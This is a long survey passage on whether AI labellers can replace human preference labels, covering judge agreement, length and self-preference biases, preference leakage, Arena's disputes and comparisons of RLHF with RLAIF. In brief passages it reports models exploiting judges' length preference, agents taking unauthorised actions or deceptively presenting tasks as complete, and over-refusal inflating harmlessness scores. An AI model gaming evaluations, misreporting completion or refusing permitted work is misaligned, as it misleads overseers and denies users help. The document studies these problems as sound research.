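Newer models have not clearly improved on older ones in agreement with human judgements. He et al. gave Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 the same items as the older judges, which included GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, and found no consistent gain. This is the most direct evidence because the items and human ratings stayed the same, but it covers only ratings of software texts and may not carry over to chat.

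*Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro, 2026) tested six current but smaller or cheaper models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma 4, on 120 pairs of answers. Six people judged the pairs, and the team dropped one who agreed less with the rest. Agreement was measured with a version of kappa that gives half credit when only one of two judges calls a tie. The models scored between 0.21 and 0.32 against the remaining five people, who scored between 0.30 and 0.41 against one another, so the best model was near the bottom of the human range. In 63% of the disagreements between people, one called a tie and the other preferred one of the answers. When a model and a person both chose an answer, their agreement was between 0.69 and 0.75.

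Some recent studies report much higher agreement, but often on narrower questions. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), people and a model decided whether an answer broke one particular rule. The model agreed with people 86.7% of the time, compared with 88.9% agreement between people. Human agreement was much lower in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), where people chose the more persuasive of two arguments and agreed on 56.0% of pairs. The AI judge still agreed with the other annotators at least as often as the person it replaced in 84.1% of comparisons.

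In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), AI labels matched the majority judgement of three people on 81.3% of 400 pairs of caregiving dialogues, with a kappa of 0.64. The model scored each response separately, and the researchers counted scores less than 0.05 apart as a tie, a threshold they had chosen by looking at pairs that people called ties. This is a sensible way to calibrate a labeller, but it probably makes agreement higher than it would be on new data.

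An agreement percentage alone is not enough to decide whether a model can replace human labellers, so *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) proposes a statistical test. The test starts with several people's labels for each item, replaces one label at random with the model's, and checks whether agreement within the panel falls. By default, the model passes if the test can rule out an increase in disagreement of more than about 10%. About 100 items were often enough to run the test. The paper reports results for 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or 35.3%. With the best prompt for each model, they passed in 47.3%. Success depended mainly on the task.

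### Ratings against comparisons

AI and human labels can also differ because one developer asks for ratings and another for comparisons. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal and colleagues collected both for answers from Alpaca, an early open chat model. People and GPT-3.5 Turbo rated single answers from 1 to 7 and separately chose between pairs. The researchers converted the ratings into preferences, counting the higher-rated answer as the winner and equal ratings as a tie. These preferences differed from the direct choices on 59.4% of pairs for people and 58% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

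Most of these conflicts were mild, with one method producing a tie and the other a winner. The ratings and the direct comparison favoured opposite answers on 14.2% of pairs for people and 8.9% for the model. A seven-point scale makes ties likely when most answers are decent, and GPT-3.5 Turbo gave most of them a 5 or 6. UltraFeedback's ratings therefore differ from human comparisons in the form of the question as well as the labeller.

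In the direct comparisons, 47.1% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's labels were "equal", compared with 30.9% of people's. Bansal and colleagues describe this as hedging, but some of those ties must reflect sensitivity to the order of the answers, because the study showed the model each pair in both orders and recorded "equal" whenever its choice changed.

### Random and systematic error

Agreement rates combine two kinds of error that affect training very differently. AlpacaFarm shows the harmless side of random error, because Dubois and colleagues deliberately flipped 25% of the simulated labels to imitate human inconsistency. Let $p$ be the probability that a label favours answer A before the flip. Afterwards, a label favours A if it did so before and stayed the same, or if it favoured B and the flip reversed it:

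$$p' = 0.75p + 0.25(1-p) = 0.25 + 0.5p$$

If a quarter of preference labels are flipped at random, a 0.9 probability that the better answer is preferred becomes 0.7, 0.6 becomes 0.55, and 0.5 stays at 0.5. This halves the gap from an even split, but the better answer remains the favourite, so a reward model can still learn the correct order with enough labels. It needs many more, about four times as many for close pairs, to detect the difference with the same confidence. Noise can do real damage when data is limited. In AlpacaFarm, flipping labels mattered most in reproducing the over-optimisation that occurred with human labels.

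A labeller's consistent bias towards longer answers can reverse the order of people's preferences, and collecting more labels will not correct this. Suppose people slightly prefer the shorter of two answers, choosing it 55% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, the longer answer then scores 0.2 lower. If a labeller always adds 0.4 to the longer answer's score, that answer ends up 0.2 ahead, and the labeller chooses it 55% of the time.

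*Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) compared Gemini 3.1 Pro's ratings with the human majority on 30 questions. They never differed by more than one point, but the differences were systematic. Gemini was stricter than people in all seven cases where they differed on completeness, and consistently more generous on structural clarity.

These results partly test Lambert's rule of thumb that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. Dubois and colleagues estimated noise, which they call variance, as how often one label differs from the majority of three others from the same source. It was 0.35 for people and 0.1 for a single GPT-4 prompt, which supports the part of the rule about noise. Their pool of 13 simulated annotators had a variance of 0.26 even before the deliberate flips, because its members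 used different models and prompts.

AI labels can change when the same question is repeated. The GPT-4 prompt used a temperature of 0, which makes a model's output as predictable as possible, but Casu and colleagues used 0.7 and gave each model the same questions twice. In one of their tests, Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict changed on 116 of 438 pairs (26%). For the most consistent model, DiffusionGemma, about 3% of verdicts changed, averaged over all the tests. A developer can reduce this noise by lowering the temperature or averaging several answers, much as NVIDIA averaged human labels.

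The second half of the rule is much harder to test. Dubois and colleagues estimated bias as the rate at which the majority of four AI labels differs from the majority of four human labels. The rate was 0.33 for the GPT-4 prompt and 0.35 to 0.38 for the simulated pools. This definition sets human bias to zero because it treats human labels as the standard, so it can't detect errors that people share.

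It also exaggerates the bias of the AI labellers, because four people are too few for a reliable majority. If each person picks the more popular answer 75% of the time, as in the earlier example, and a coin flip decides ties, the majorities of two separate groups of four would differ on 26% of pairs. Even a labeller that always picked the more popular answer would have a "bias" of about 0.16. GPT-4, with a measured bias of 0.33, may still differ systematically from people, but probably by much less than 0.33.

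### Biases of AI and human labellers

The clearest bias that people and models share is towards longer answers. In AlpacaFarm, people chose the longer answer 62% of the time and the simulated annotators 64%. People preferred answers with lists 69% of the time and the simulated annotators 63%. Longer answers are sometimes better, so preferring them is not always an error. But if both groups overrate length, that shared error raises the agreement rate.

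Not every study finds a preference for longer answers. In *Peering Through Preferences*, neither people nor GPT-3.5 Turbo noticeably preferred them. All the answers came from one model with a limit of 128 tokens, which left little room for padding.

Position bias is known mainly as a problem of AI labellers. The simulated annotators in AlpacaFarm often chose whichever answer came first, so Dubois and colleagues randomised the order, which turns a systematic error into a random one. Lee and colleagues asked for a judgement in both orders, which removes more of the error but takes twice as many queries. Length bias has no equally simple fix, because changing an answer's length also changes the answer.

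A third bias is self-preference, a model's tendency to favour text it wrote itself. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* describes earlier research that found this tendency and later work that linked it to how familiar the text is to the model. Casu and colleagues compared the score each model gave its own answers with the average score from the other models, and found self-preference in some of their six judges. The bias matters for UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 scored some of its own answers. It could also matter when a developer uses one company's model both to write example answers and to label preferences.

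Adding more AI labellers helps only if they make different mistakes. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, the two models agreed exactly with each other 82.0% of the time, far more often than people did. High agreement between models may mean that they judge quality more accurately, or that they have similar preferences. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which concerns answers that contain advertising, points towards the second explanation. Combining the votes of eight models was little better than using the best one, and predicted human labels less well than Qwen3-8B, a small open model, did after it was trained on human preferences.

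The main worry about human labellers, besides a bias towards length, is that they reward sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. Lambert lists flattery among the things human labels reward, and *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) cites research that links RLHF to sycophantic models. This does not establish that people reward flattery more than AI labellers do, because many AI labellers were also trained on human preferences and may have learned the same bias.

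### Whose preferences the majority represents

A majority label also depends on who the annotators are. In the early studies, they were either three students or crowdworkers who had passed a test of agreement with the researchers. Other groups might have reached different majorities because their judgements differed, not only because of noise.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed what 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries wrote when asked how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, appearing in 49% of responses, and no other value appeared in more than 23%. The responses averaged only 40 words, so people who left out a value may still care about it. But some requests conflicted directly. Of the 15% who mentioned whether a model should seem human, 57% wanted it to and 33% did not. Of the 11% who mentioned restrictions on content, 65% wanted them and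 23% objected.

People who asked for truth meant different things by it. Some wanted cited sources or expert consensus, some wanted to hear all sides, and some wanted unpopular views that they thought models were suppressing. Two labellers following the guideline "prefer the more truthful answer" could therefore choose opposite answers to a political question. Many respondents also attached conditions, such as wanting a model to sound human only if the user asks for it. A choice between two answers can't record that condition unless the instruction includes it.

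When people disagree in this way, a labeller can have a high agreement rate even if its labels never match the minority's preferences. Suppose 60% of people consistently prefer a warm, chatty answer and 40% consistently prefer a plain one. A labeller that always chooses the chatty answer agrees with a randomly chosen person 60% of the time and with a large group's majority almost every time, but never with the other 40%. Replacing human labels with AI labels would lose the minority's view if the human labels had preserved some of it, but not if the developer had already reduced them to majority votes.

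Omar and colleagues acknowledge that a model can pass their test even if its labels are a poor match for those of a smaller group of annotators. They suggest running the test separately within each group. Doing so requires data on each annotator's group, and many existing datasets do not identify individual annotators.

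## Chat benchmarks: how alignment gains are measured

Labels that match people's choices don't guarantee a better model, so developers also test the trained model. For chat models, they mostly use benchmarks in which the model answers a set of requests and a judge, human or AI, scores the answers. The score depends on the requests, the judge and often a reference model, and changing any of these can change the score more than a round of training does.

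### Fixed questions with a model as judge

MT-Bench, released in 2023, has 80 questions in eight categories, such as writing, mathematics and coding, and each question has a follow-up. GPT-4 rates every answer from 1 to 10, and the final score is the average of the 160 ratings. GPT-4 scored about 9 when the benchmark came out, so the scale left little room for better models to score higher.

AlpacaEval uses comparisons instead of ratings. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, describe its 805 instructions as representative of what people typed into the public demo of Alpaca. The model under test and a reference model both answer each instruction. The judge then gives a probability $p_i$ that the tested model's answer is the better one, and the average of these probabilities is the win rate:

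$$\text{win rate} = \frac{100}{805}\sum_{i=1}^{805} p_i$$

A 55% win rate can mean that a model's answers are slightly better on every instruction, with a 0.55 probability of winning each one, or that the model is certain to win on 55% of the instructions and lose on the rest.

A win rate is hard to interpret without knowing the reference model. The first version of AlpacaEval used text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, as its reference. According to Cui and colleagues, ChatGPT won 89.4% of comparisons against it and Meta's Llama 2 70B Chat won 92.7%, which left little room to measure further progress. AlpacaEval 2.0 made GPT-4 Turbo both the reference and the judge. With this setup, a later version of the model behind ChatGPT won only 9.2%.

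Arena-Hard has 500 difficult questions taken from Arena, a public website where people vote on models' answers. A judge model compares each answer with a reference answer, and the result is again a win rate. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) cites a rank correlation of 96.7% between Arena-Hard and human votes on Arena's hard prompts. A rank correlation of 100% would mean both put the models in the same order.

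Such correlations offer limited reassurance for alignment research because they usually cover models of very different strength, which almost any sensible judge can tell apart. A researcher comparing two sets of labels has two versions of the same model, which may differ by only a few points.

### Gaining win rate by writing more

Dubois and colleagues tested how far length alone could move AlpacaEval's scores. They had several models answer the instructions normally, then with a request to be concise, and then with a request for as much detail as possible. GPT-4 Turbo is the clearest case, because its opponent is its own normal answers:

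| Request added to the prompt | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 22.9% | 41.9% |
| None | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Give as much detail as possible | 64.3% | 51.6% |

One extra sentence in the prompt raised the ordinary win rate by 14.3 points, although the model was the same.

The length-controlled score is an estimate of what the win rate would be if the two models' answers were equally long. To get it, the team fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

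$$P(\text{model wins}) = \sigma\big(a + b\tanh(d) + c_x\big)$$

Here $a$ is the model's general advantage over the reference, $b$ is the strength of the length effect, and $d$ is the difference in length between the two answers, divided by the standard deviation of that difference. The term $c_x$ accounts for some instructions suiting one model better than the other. Because $\tanh$ flattens out, extra text adds very little once an answer is already much longer. After fitting the regression, the team sets $d$ to zero and averages the predictions over all instructions.

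Suppose a model is exactly as good as the reference, so $a$ and $c_x$ are zero, but its answers are one standard deviation longer. If $b$ is 0.8, the length term is $0.8 \times \tanh(1)$, or about 0.61, and the predicted win rate is $\sigma(0.61)$, or about 65%. Without the length term, the win rate is 50%, so length explains the whole gain in this example.

For the real GPT-4 Turbo, the correction reduced the gain from 14.3 points to 1.6. The remaining gain may be a real benefit of detail or a length effect that the regression did not capture. The concise answers still lost 8.1 points after correction, perhaps because they left out useful information.

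The correction also changed the order of models on the leaderboard. Snorkel's Mistral model, trained with DPO and combined with best-of-16 selection, had a win rate of 34.9% with answers averaging 2,616 characters. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 had a win rate of 15.8% with answers averaging 1,140 characters. With length control, their win rates were nearly equal, at 30.0% and 30.2%. The largest falls in rank were among open models that had gone through preference training. Dubois and colleagues say this fits the hypothesis that open models had been exploiting the judge's preference for length.

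Length control raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though the improvement may be partly due to chance (p = 0.07).

The estimate is also reliable only if answer lengths vary enough. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* points out that each model has to produce some long answers and some short ones, and that AlpacaEval doesn't check whether it does. If a model's answers are always much longer than the reference's, the regression has to extrapolate to estimate how the model would do at equal length. This is a particular risk after preference training, which can make nearly all of a model's answers longer.

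### Ratings from public votes

Arena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena, uses people as judges. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one of them or a tie. There is no fixed list of questions. In 2026, Arena reported more than 82 million votes and 10 million monthly users.

A model's share of wins would be a poor score, because some models face stronger opponents than others. Arena therefore fits the Bradley–Terry model, with one hidden score for each chat model instead of one for each answer. On Arena's scale, the chance that model A beats model B, leaving ties aside, is

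$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the two ratings. A lead of 100 points means that A wins 64% of the time. With a lead of 10 points, A wins 51.4% of the time, which few users would notice.

Voters can reward presentation as well as content. In August 2024, *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang) added four style features to the regression: the length of the answer and its numbers of headers, lists and pieces of bold text. Each feature is the difference between the two answers' values divided by their sum, so a gap between 500 and 520 tokens counts as about 0.02, and one between 20 and 40 tokens as 0.33.

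Length had by far the largest effect of the four. When style was controlled for, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Llama rose to third.

Style control has the same weakness as AlpacaEval's correction, because both rely on patterns in existing answers rather than an experiment. An answer that sets out its reasoning may be both longer and more likely to be right, so the regression can attribute some of the benefit of the reasoning to length. Arena publishes its text rankings with and without style control, so readers can see how much the adjustment affects a particular model.

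Public votes also need filtering and correction for bias. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the company removes around 10% of votes because the prompts are repetitive, and another group of less than 4% because the user tried to make a model reveal its name. In 2026 Arena began turning some ordinary chats into comparisons partway through. Voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left, and models from the same company as the earlier replies had an advantage. Arena now estimates both effects in the regression and removes them.

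### Which benchmarks are still useful in late 2026

| Benchmark | Judge | Score | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | GPT-4 | Average rating from 1 to 10 | Saturated |
| AlpacaEval, first version | GPT-4 | Win rate against text-davinci-003 | Saturated and replaced by version 2.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 with length control | GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo at equal length | Too dated for leading models, but usable for experiments on small ones |
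| Arena-Hard, original version | A language model | Win rate against a reference model | Close to its ceiling for the strongest models, but still in research use |
| Arena, text | Members of the public | Bradley–Terry rating | In use |

AlpacaEval 2.0 still relies on a judge and reference from November 2023, and a judge much weaker than the models it compares is likely to miss errors. For Arena-Hard, the top win rate listed on Wizwand, a website that collects published results, is 98.11%. But the same site's *General Chat on ArenaHard v1.0* shows that researchers were still using the benchmark in March 2026 to compare training methods for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. The model scored 70.7% before training and up to 82.75% afterward, so the benchmark could still separate models of that size.

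Arena can't saturate in the same way, because its visitors' prompts and the competing models keep changing. It was still adding new models to its text ranking in late October 2026. It has also tried to make the questions harder by grouping difficult prompts separately. Its hard category covers about a third of all prompts, and Arena Expert, introduced in November 2025, keeps only the 5.5% that require the most specialised reasoning.

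In July 2026, Arena launched AutoEval, an automatic judge that rates new models before the public has voted on them. AutoEval is a reward model trained on millions of Arena votes. It scores a new model's answers to real users' prompts, and Arena turns these scores into a rating. Arena trained one version on votes up to the end of April 2026 and tested it on models released later. The rank correlation between AutoEval's ratings and the live ratings was above 0.98. The reward model also predicted individual votes 8% to 10% more accurately than general-purpose judges, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

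That is a substantial advantage for training on human choices, at least when the goal is to predict more of them. But AutoEval reproduces the preferences of Arena's voters, including any mistakes they make consistently. It also works best when the difference between models is large. When two models' live ratings were more than 10 points apart, AutoEval picked the better one over 90% of the time. Even Arena's live votes can't reliably separate models within 5 points of each other.

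### People and models judging the same answers

Judges can disagree about many individual pairs and still agree on which model is better, because their disagreements cancel out in the win rate. Cui and colleagues provide a small test. GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet and the three students from their agreement study compared the trained model's answers with those of a reference model on three sets of questions. The team dropped pairs on which all three students gave different verdicts, which left 266. The human figures use the students' majority verdicts.

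| Result for the trained model | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Sonnet | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, wins | 83.9% | 95.1% | 78.5% |
| Evol-Instruct, wins | 57.1% | 59.6% | 68.1% |
| Evol-Instruct, ties | 8.8% | 1.4% | 17.6% |
| Evol-Instruct, losses | 34.1% | 39.0% | 14.3% |
| UltraChat, wins | 61.0% | 73.5% | 46.3% |
| UltraChat, ties | 17.1% | 6.8% | 19.5% |
| UltraChat, losses | 21.9% | 19.7% | 34.1% |
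| Average wins | 67.3% | 76.1% | 64.3% |

The average scores from GPT-4 and from people are only 3 points apart, and Cui and colleagues describe the human results as mostly consistent with GPT-4's. The differences on individual benchmarks are much larger, but they partly cancel in the average. On Evol-Instruct, a set of complex instructions, people gave the model 11 points more than GPT-4 did. On UltraChat, a set of general conversations, they gave it almost 15 points less.

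GPT-4's verdicts suggest that the model does slightly better on UltraChat than on Evol-Instruct, but people's verdicts suggest that it does much better on Evol-Instruct. A developer who used GPT-4's verdicts to decide what to work on next could easily choose the wrong area.

The percentages imply small samples, 91 pairs for Evol-Instruct and 82 for UltraChat. The differences in wins are therefore 10 and 12 pairs, and some of that could be chance. Even so, the close averages are weak evidence that GPT-4 can stand in for people on a particular type of question.

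Claude 3 Sonnet's average was almost 9 points above GPT-4's, so the choice of AI judge mattered more here than the choice between GPT-4 and people. Dubois and colleagues found the same kind of variation on AlpacaEval. Five models ranked in the same order under each of three judges, but the gaps between them changed a lot, so the measured size of an improvement may depend on the judge even when the ranking doesn't. Mistral Large led the June 2023 version of GPT-4 by 2.5 points when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, 7.7 with Claude 3 Opus and 11.2 with Mistral Large itself.

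### When the labeller and the judge are related

In UltraFeedback's main results, GPT-4 both labeled the training pairs and judged the trained models, so its biases could raise the scores. If GPT-4 favors bulleted lists, for example, training makes lists more common and the score goes up, whether or not users like them. The human verdicts on the 266 pairs are valuable because they don't depend on GPT-4's judgment. People also preferred the trained model overall, so its success was not only due to GPT-4's biases.

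Human evaluation can be circular too. If the same annotators label the training data and judge the result, a model trained on their labels has an advantage because it has learned their particular tastes. A fair comparison of human and AI labels needs judges who supplied neither set.

A judge can also be biased towards another model that was trained on the judge's own outputs, which Li and colleagues call preference leakage. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. They then fine-tuned copies of two open-weight base models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers. Finally, the three large models judged the models trained on one another's answers.

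The leakage score measures how much better a student does when its own teacher is the judge. Let $w_{\text{own}}$ be the student's win rate according to its own teacher and $w_{\text{other}}$ its win rate according to the rival's teacher. The student's excess is

$$\frac{w_{\text{own}} - \bar{w}}{\bar{w}}, \qquad \bar{w} = \frac{w_{\text{own}} + w_{\text{other}}}{2},$$

and the leakage score is the average excess of the two students. If each student wins 62% of comparisons according to its own teacher and 38% according to the other, the average is 50% and the score is 24%.

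For GPT-4o and Gemini, the Mistral students had almost exactly that score, 23.6%, and the Qwen students had 27.9%. The scores for Llama and Gemini were 16.4% and 21.9%, but those for GPT-4o and Llama were close to zero, at −0.1% and 1.7%. All the large effects involve Gemini. One explanation is that GPT-4o and Llama favour the same style of answer. If so, swapping one judge for the other would not reveal that bias, and a score near zero would not show that either is neutral.

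Leakage was lower when the judge and the student were less closely related. Li and colleagues kept the GPT-4o and Gemini students but replaced the judges with other models from the same two families. The score fell to 8.9% with GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro as judges, and was 2.8% with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. Leakage also occurred indirectly. When a model trained on a judge's answers wrote the training data for a second model, the judge still favoured the second model, with scores of 19.3% and 22.3%.

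The form of training also made a large difference. In a further experiment, GPT-4o and Gemini chose between existing answers instead of writing their own, and the students learned from these choices through DPO. The leakage score was 5.2% instead of 23.6%. The experiment covered only one base model and one pair of judges, but the result makes sense, since a label carries much less of a model's style than a full answer does.

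A judge from the same family as the data generator could therefore favour a model that imitates the generator's answers over one that learned only from its labels. Even the smaller bias matters when two training methods are expected to differ only slightly. If the bias is symmetrical, a score of 5.2% means that a student wins about 52.6% of comparisons with one judge and 47.4% with the other.

The bias seems to come mainly from style. The judges were no better than chance at recognising their own students' answers, but a small classifier could identify which of the three teachers a student had learned from with 82.4% accuracy. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the leakage between GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Mathematical questions, which usually have one right answer, showed the least leakage, while writing and programming showed more.

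On pairs with human labels, changing the judge's prompt left GPT-4's bias towards its own student models about the same, while adjusting the scores with a separate set of examples cut the bias by more than half. People can also game automatic judges, so a high score from one is weak evidence unless human raters or an unrelated test confirm it.

### The dispute over Arena

Human votes avoid at least the direct form of preference leakage, but a public ranking has other weaknesses. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed records of two million comparisons involving 243 models. The paper discloses that several team members worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena.

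Singh and colleagues mainly objected to private testing, which let developers enter several unreleased versions of a model under false names, see the scores and publish only the best version. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the month or so before it released Llama 4.

Picking the highest of many scores inflates the result even if the model versions are equally good. If a developer enters 27 identical models and random variation in the votes gives each rating a standard error of 6 points, the highest rating will on average be about 12 points above the true one. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* acknowledges this effect but estimates it at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. It adds that the inflation disappears as new votes arrive, and that the gains of over 100 points in the critics' paper came from a simulation with an arbitrary spread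 of scores.

LMArena is right that fresh votes remove the luck, but a developer who privately tests 27 versions can still find the one that Arena's voters like best. LMArena considers this a good thing, because a benchmark should help developers find their best models. Singh and colleagues fear that it produces models suited to Arena rather than to users in general. Who is right depends on how closely Arena's voters and prompts resemble a model's intended users and tasks.

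The two sides also argued about data. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. In a controlled experiment, they increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, and its win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objects that a language model judges Arena-Hard, so the result isn't direct evidence about human votes. But Arena-Hard's questions come from Arena, and the experiment suggests that access to Arena's prompts and votes is a considerable advantage.

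One disagreement, over the share of open models, is mostly about definitions. LMArena puts the share at 40.9% and rejects the paper's figure of about 9%, which covers only models the paper classes as fully open source. Adding the paper's 29.7% for open-weight models gives 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

Singh and colleagues also found that Arena had quietly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although its official list of retired models had only 47. Of the models removed this way, 64% had open weights or were fully open source. A removed model stops collecting votes while the mix of prompts and opponents keeps changing, which can make its rating unreliable.

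Arena has since changed some of its rules. Since September 2025, it has marked a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release. In its April 2026 policy, Arena also promises a public list of retired models (Arena, 2026). Any developer may test several versions if capacity allows, with no fixed limit on the number. Developers can still withdraw an unreleased model, and Arena reports that model's results only to them. Arena therefore still has not met the critics' first demand, that it publish every score permanently.

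The version of an open-weight model that gets a high rating may not be the one people can download. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, for example, appeared on Arena in April 2025 as an experimental version. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised "to optimize for human preference". Arena then added the version Meta had released for download.

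### Chat scores and other abilities

Even an accurate measure of preference covers only part of what a developer needs to know. UltraFeedback's PPO run raised the model's average win rate on three chat benchmarks by 16.8 points. On the standard question-answering and multiple-choice benchmarks that Cui and colleagues also ran, the model's average rose from 63.3 to 64.3. Its score rose from 19.4 to 22.1 on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, but fell from 85.0 to 83.5 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages.

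Preference data mostly teaches a model which of its possible answers to give, and earlier work on human feedback had led Cui and colleagues to expect a small gain in knowledge, so this result doesn't mean the training failed. The chat score isn't a measure of general ability. Their 13-billion-parameter model won more often than it lost against GPT-3.5 Turbo on Evol-Instruct, but it was behind on mathematics and code. A test with answers that software can check reveals this kind of gap much more reliably than an overall win rate.

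Truthfulness needs its own test because voters rarely check facts. In July 2026, Arena began publishing a ranking that combines votes with factual accuracy. Arena extracts claims from the two answers in each comparison, has search agents check them on the web, and compares the answers' average accuracy. Across about 130,000 text comparisons, 87% of the claims were true.

Human preference and factual accuracy had only a weak positive correlation. Most of the models that voters liked best lost points as accuracy received more weight, and so did most open models. A long answer full of facts can impress a voter and still contain several errors. Accuracy alone would also be a bad target, since a model that says nothing informative makes no false claims. Arena gives accuracy a weight of 25% by default.

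A dedicated test can also show how much even leading models could improve. In December 2025, the best of 15 models scored 68.8% on FACTS, a set of factuality benchmarks from Google DeepMind (2025).

Chat benchmarks can easily miss safety problems because most of their requests are harmless, so they rarely test whether a model would help with a dangerous one. Cui and colleagues did not deliberately include safety conversations in UltraFeedback, and they warn that models trained on it may still behave harmfully when a user tries to provoke them. A safety test also has to include harmless requests that sound dangerous. Otherwise a model could get a perfect score by refusing everything, much as Anthropic's early models learned to be evasive.

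When a model acts as an agent, a good final message can hide what it did along the way. In June 2026, Arena introduced a separate ranking for agents based on what happens in real sessions, such as whether users have to correct the model. Arena added an Alignment Index in October, according to its *Product Changelog* (2026). The index measures how often agents take unauthorised actions, make false attributions or deceptively present a task as complete.

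## Training experiments that compare human and AI labels

Few researchers have trained two models that differ only in who labelled the preference pairs, because this requires two sets of labels for the same pairs, two training runs and people to judge the results. More often, researchers compare existing datasets that also differ in other ways.

### Swapping only the labels

Lee and colleagues came closest to the ideal experiment. They took human-labelled pairs of Reddit post summaries from OpenAI's dataset and pairs of replies from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, then had Google's PaLM 2 Large label the same pairs. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, and used each to train a copy of the same SFT model by reinforcement learning.

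People ranked the resulting summaries and helpful replies from best to worst. For harmlessness, they rated each reply separately because many replies were equally safe. Training lengthened the summaries from an average of 132 characters to 161 with human labels and 164 with AI labels, so the team also estimated the results for summaries of equal length.

| Human verdict | As measured | At equal length |
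|---|---|---|
| Summaries: AI labels beat SFT | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries: human labels beat SFT | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries: AI labels beat human labels | 50% | 47% |
| Helpfulness: AI labels beat SFT | 63% | 61% |
| Helpfulness: human labels beat SFT | 64% | 61% |
| Helpfulness: AI labels beat human labels | 52% | 50% |
| Harmless replies: SFT | 64% | 64% |
| Harmless replies: human labels | 76% | 78% |
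| Harmless replies: AI labels | 88% | 91% |

On summaries and helpfulness, human and AI labels worked about equally well. None of the differences was statistically significant, but the experiment could have missed a small one. The team collected about 2,000 sets of outputs across all its evaluations, with three raters for each set. If one comparison used 500 of these sets, its margin of error would be about 4 points in either direction.

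The AI labels had a clear advantage on harmlessness, although refusing more often would also raise a model's harmless rate.

All the trained models were PaLM 2 Extra-Small, which is not open-weight, so the result applies to open-weight models only by analogy, though the training steps are the same.

Even this experiment changed slightly more than the labels. The AI labels were probabilities, while the human labels recorded only which response the person chose. For summaries, the two reward models also started from different versions of PaLM 2 Extra-Small, because the one trained on human labels was more accurate when it started from a version without SFT. The AI labels also depended on human labels, which a developer might not have. The team tried about ten labelling prompts for each task on 3,000 to 4,000 human-labelled pairs and kept the prompt whose labels matched the human ones most often.

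Reward models trained on human labels predicted held-out human choices more accurately than those trained on AI labels. The accuracies were 79.3% versus 74.2% for summaries, 76.0% versus 67.8% for helpfulness, and 72.1% versus 69.7% for harmlessness. Yet the policies trained with the reward models trained on AI labels did as well or better. One likely reason is that the held-out labels came from the same datasets as the human training labels, so a reward model could score well by learning the habits of particular labellers. Learning those habits is of little use when other people judge the final model.

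### A lead for human labels on LLaMA 7B

Dubois and colleagues ran a similar experiment on Meta's LLaMA 7B, whose weights researchers could download, and found that human labels produced better results. The team fine-tuned the model on 10,000 example answers and had it write pairs of answers to 10,000 other instructions. Crowdworkers and AI models each labelled the pairs, and the crowdworkers' labels cost about 3,000 dollars. The team then trained the model with PPO on each set of labels, and crowdworkers compared the trained models' answers with those from Davinci003.

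The model trained on human labels won 55% of these comparisons, the model trained on labels from a single GPT-4 prompt won 50%, and the SFT model won 44%. GPT-4's labels therefore produced a little over half the gain that human labels did.

A win rate measured on 805 instructions has a standard error of about 1.7 points. If the errors in the two win rates are independent, the standard error of their difference is

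$$\sqrt{1.7^2 + 1.7^2} \approx 2.4 \text{ points},$$

so the gap of 5 points is about two standard errors. Two equally good models would show a gap that large roughly 4% of the time. This calculation covers only the luck of the evaluation. A second training run on the same labels might also have given a somewhat different model, and the experiment doesn't show how different.

A bigger problem is that the judges came from the same small group of Mechanical Turk workers who had labelled the training pairs, which favours the model trained on human labels. Lee and colleagues' experiment probably avoided this, because OpenAI and Anthropic had collected its human labels years earlier. This difference could at least partly explain why human labels led in one experiment but not the other.

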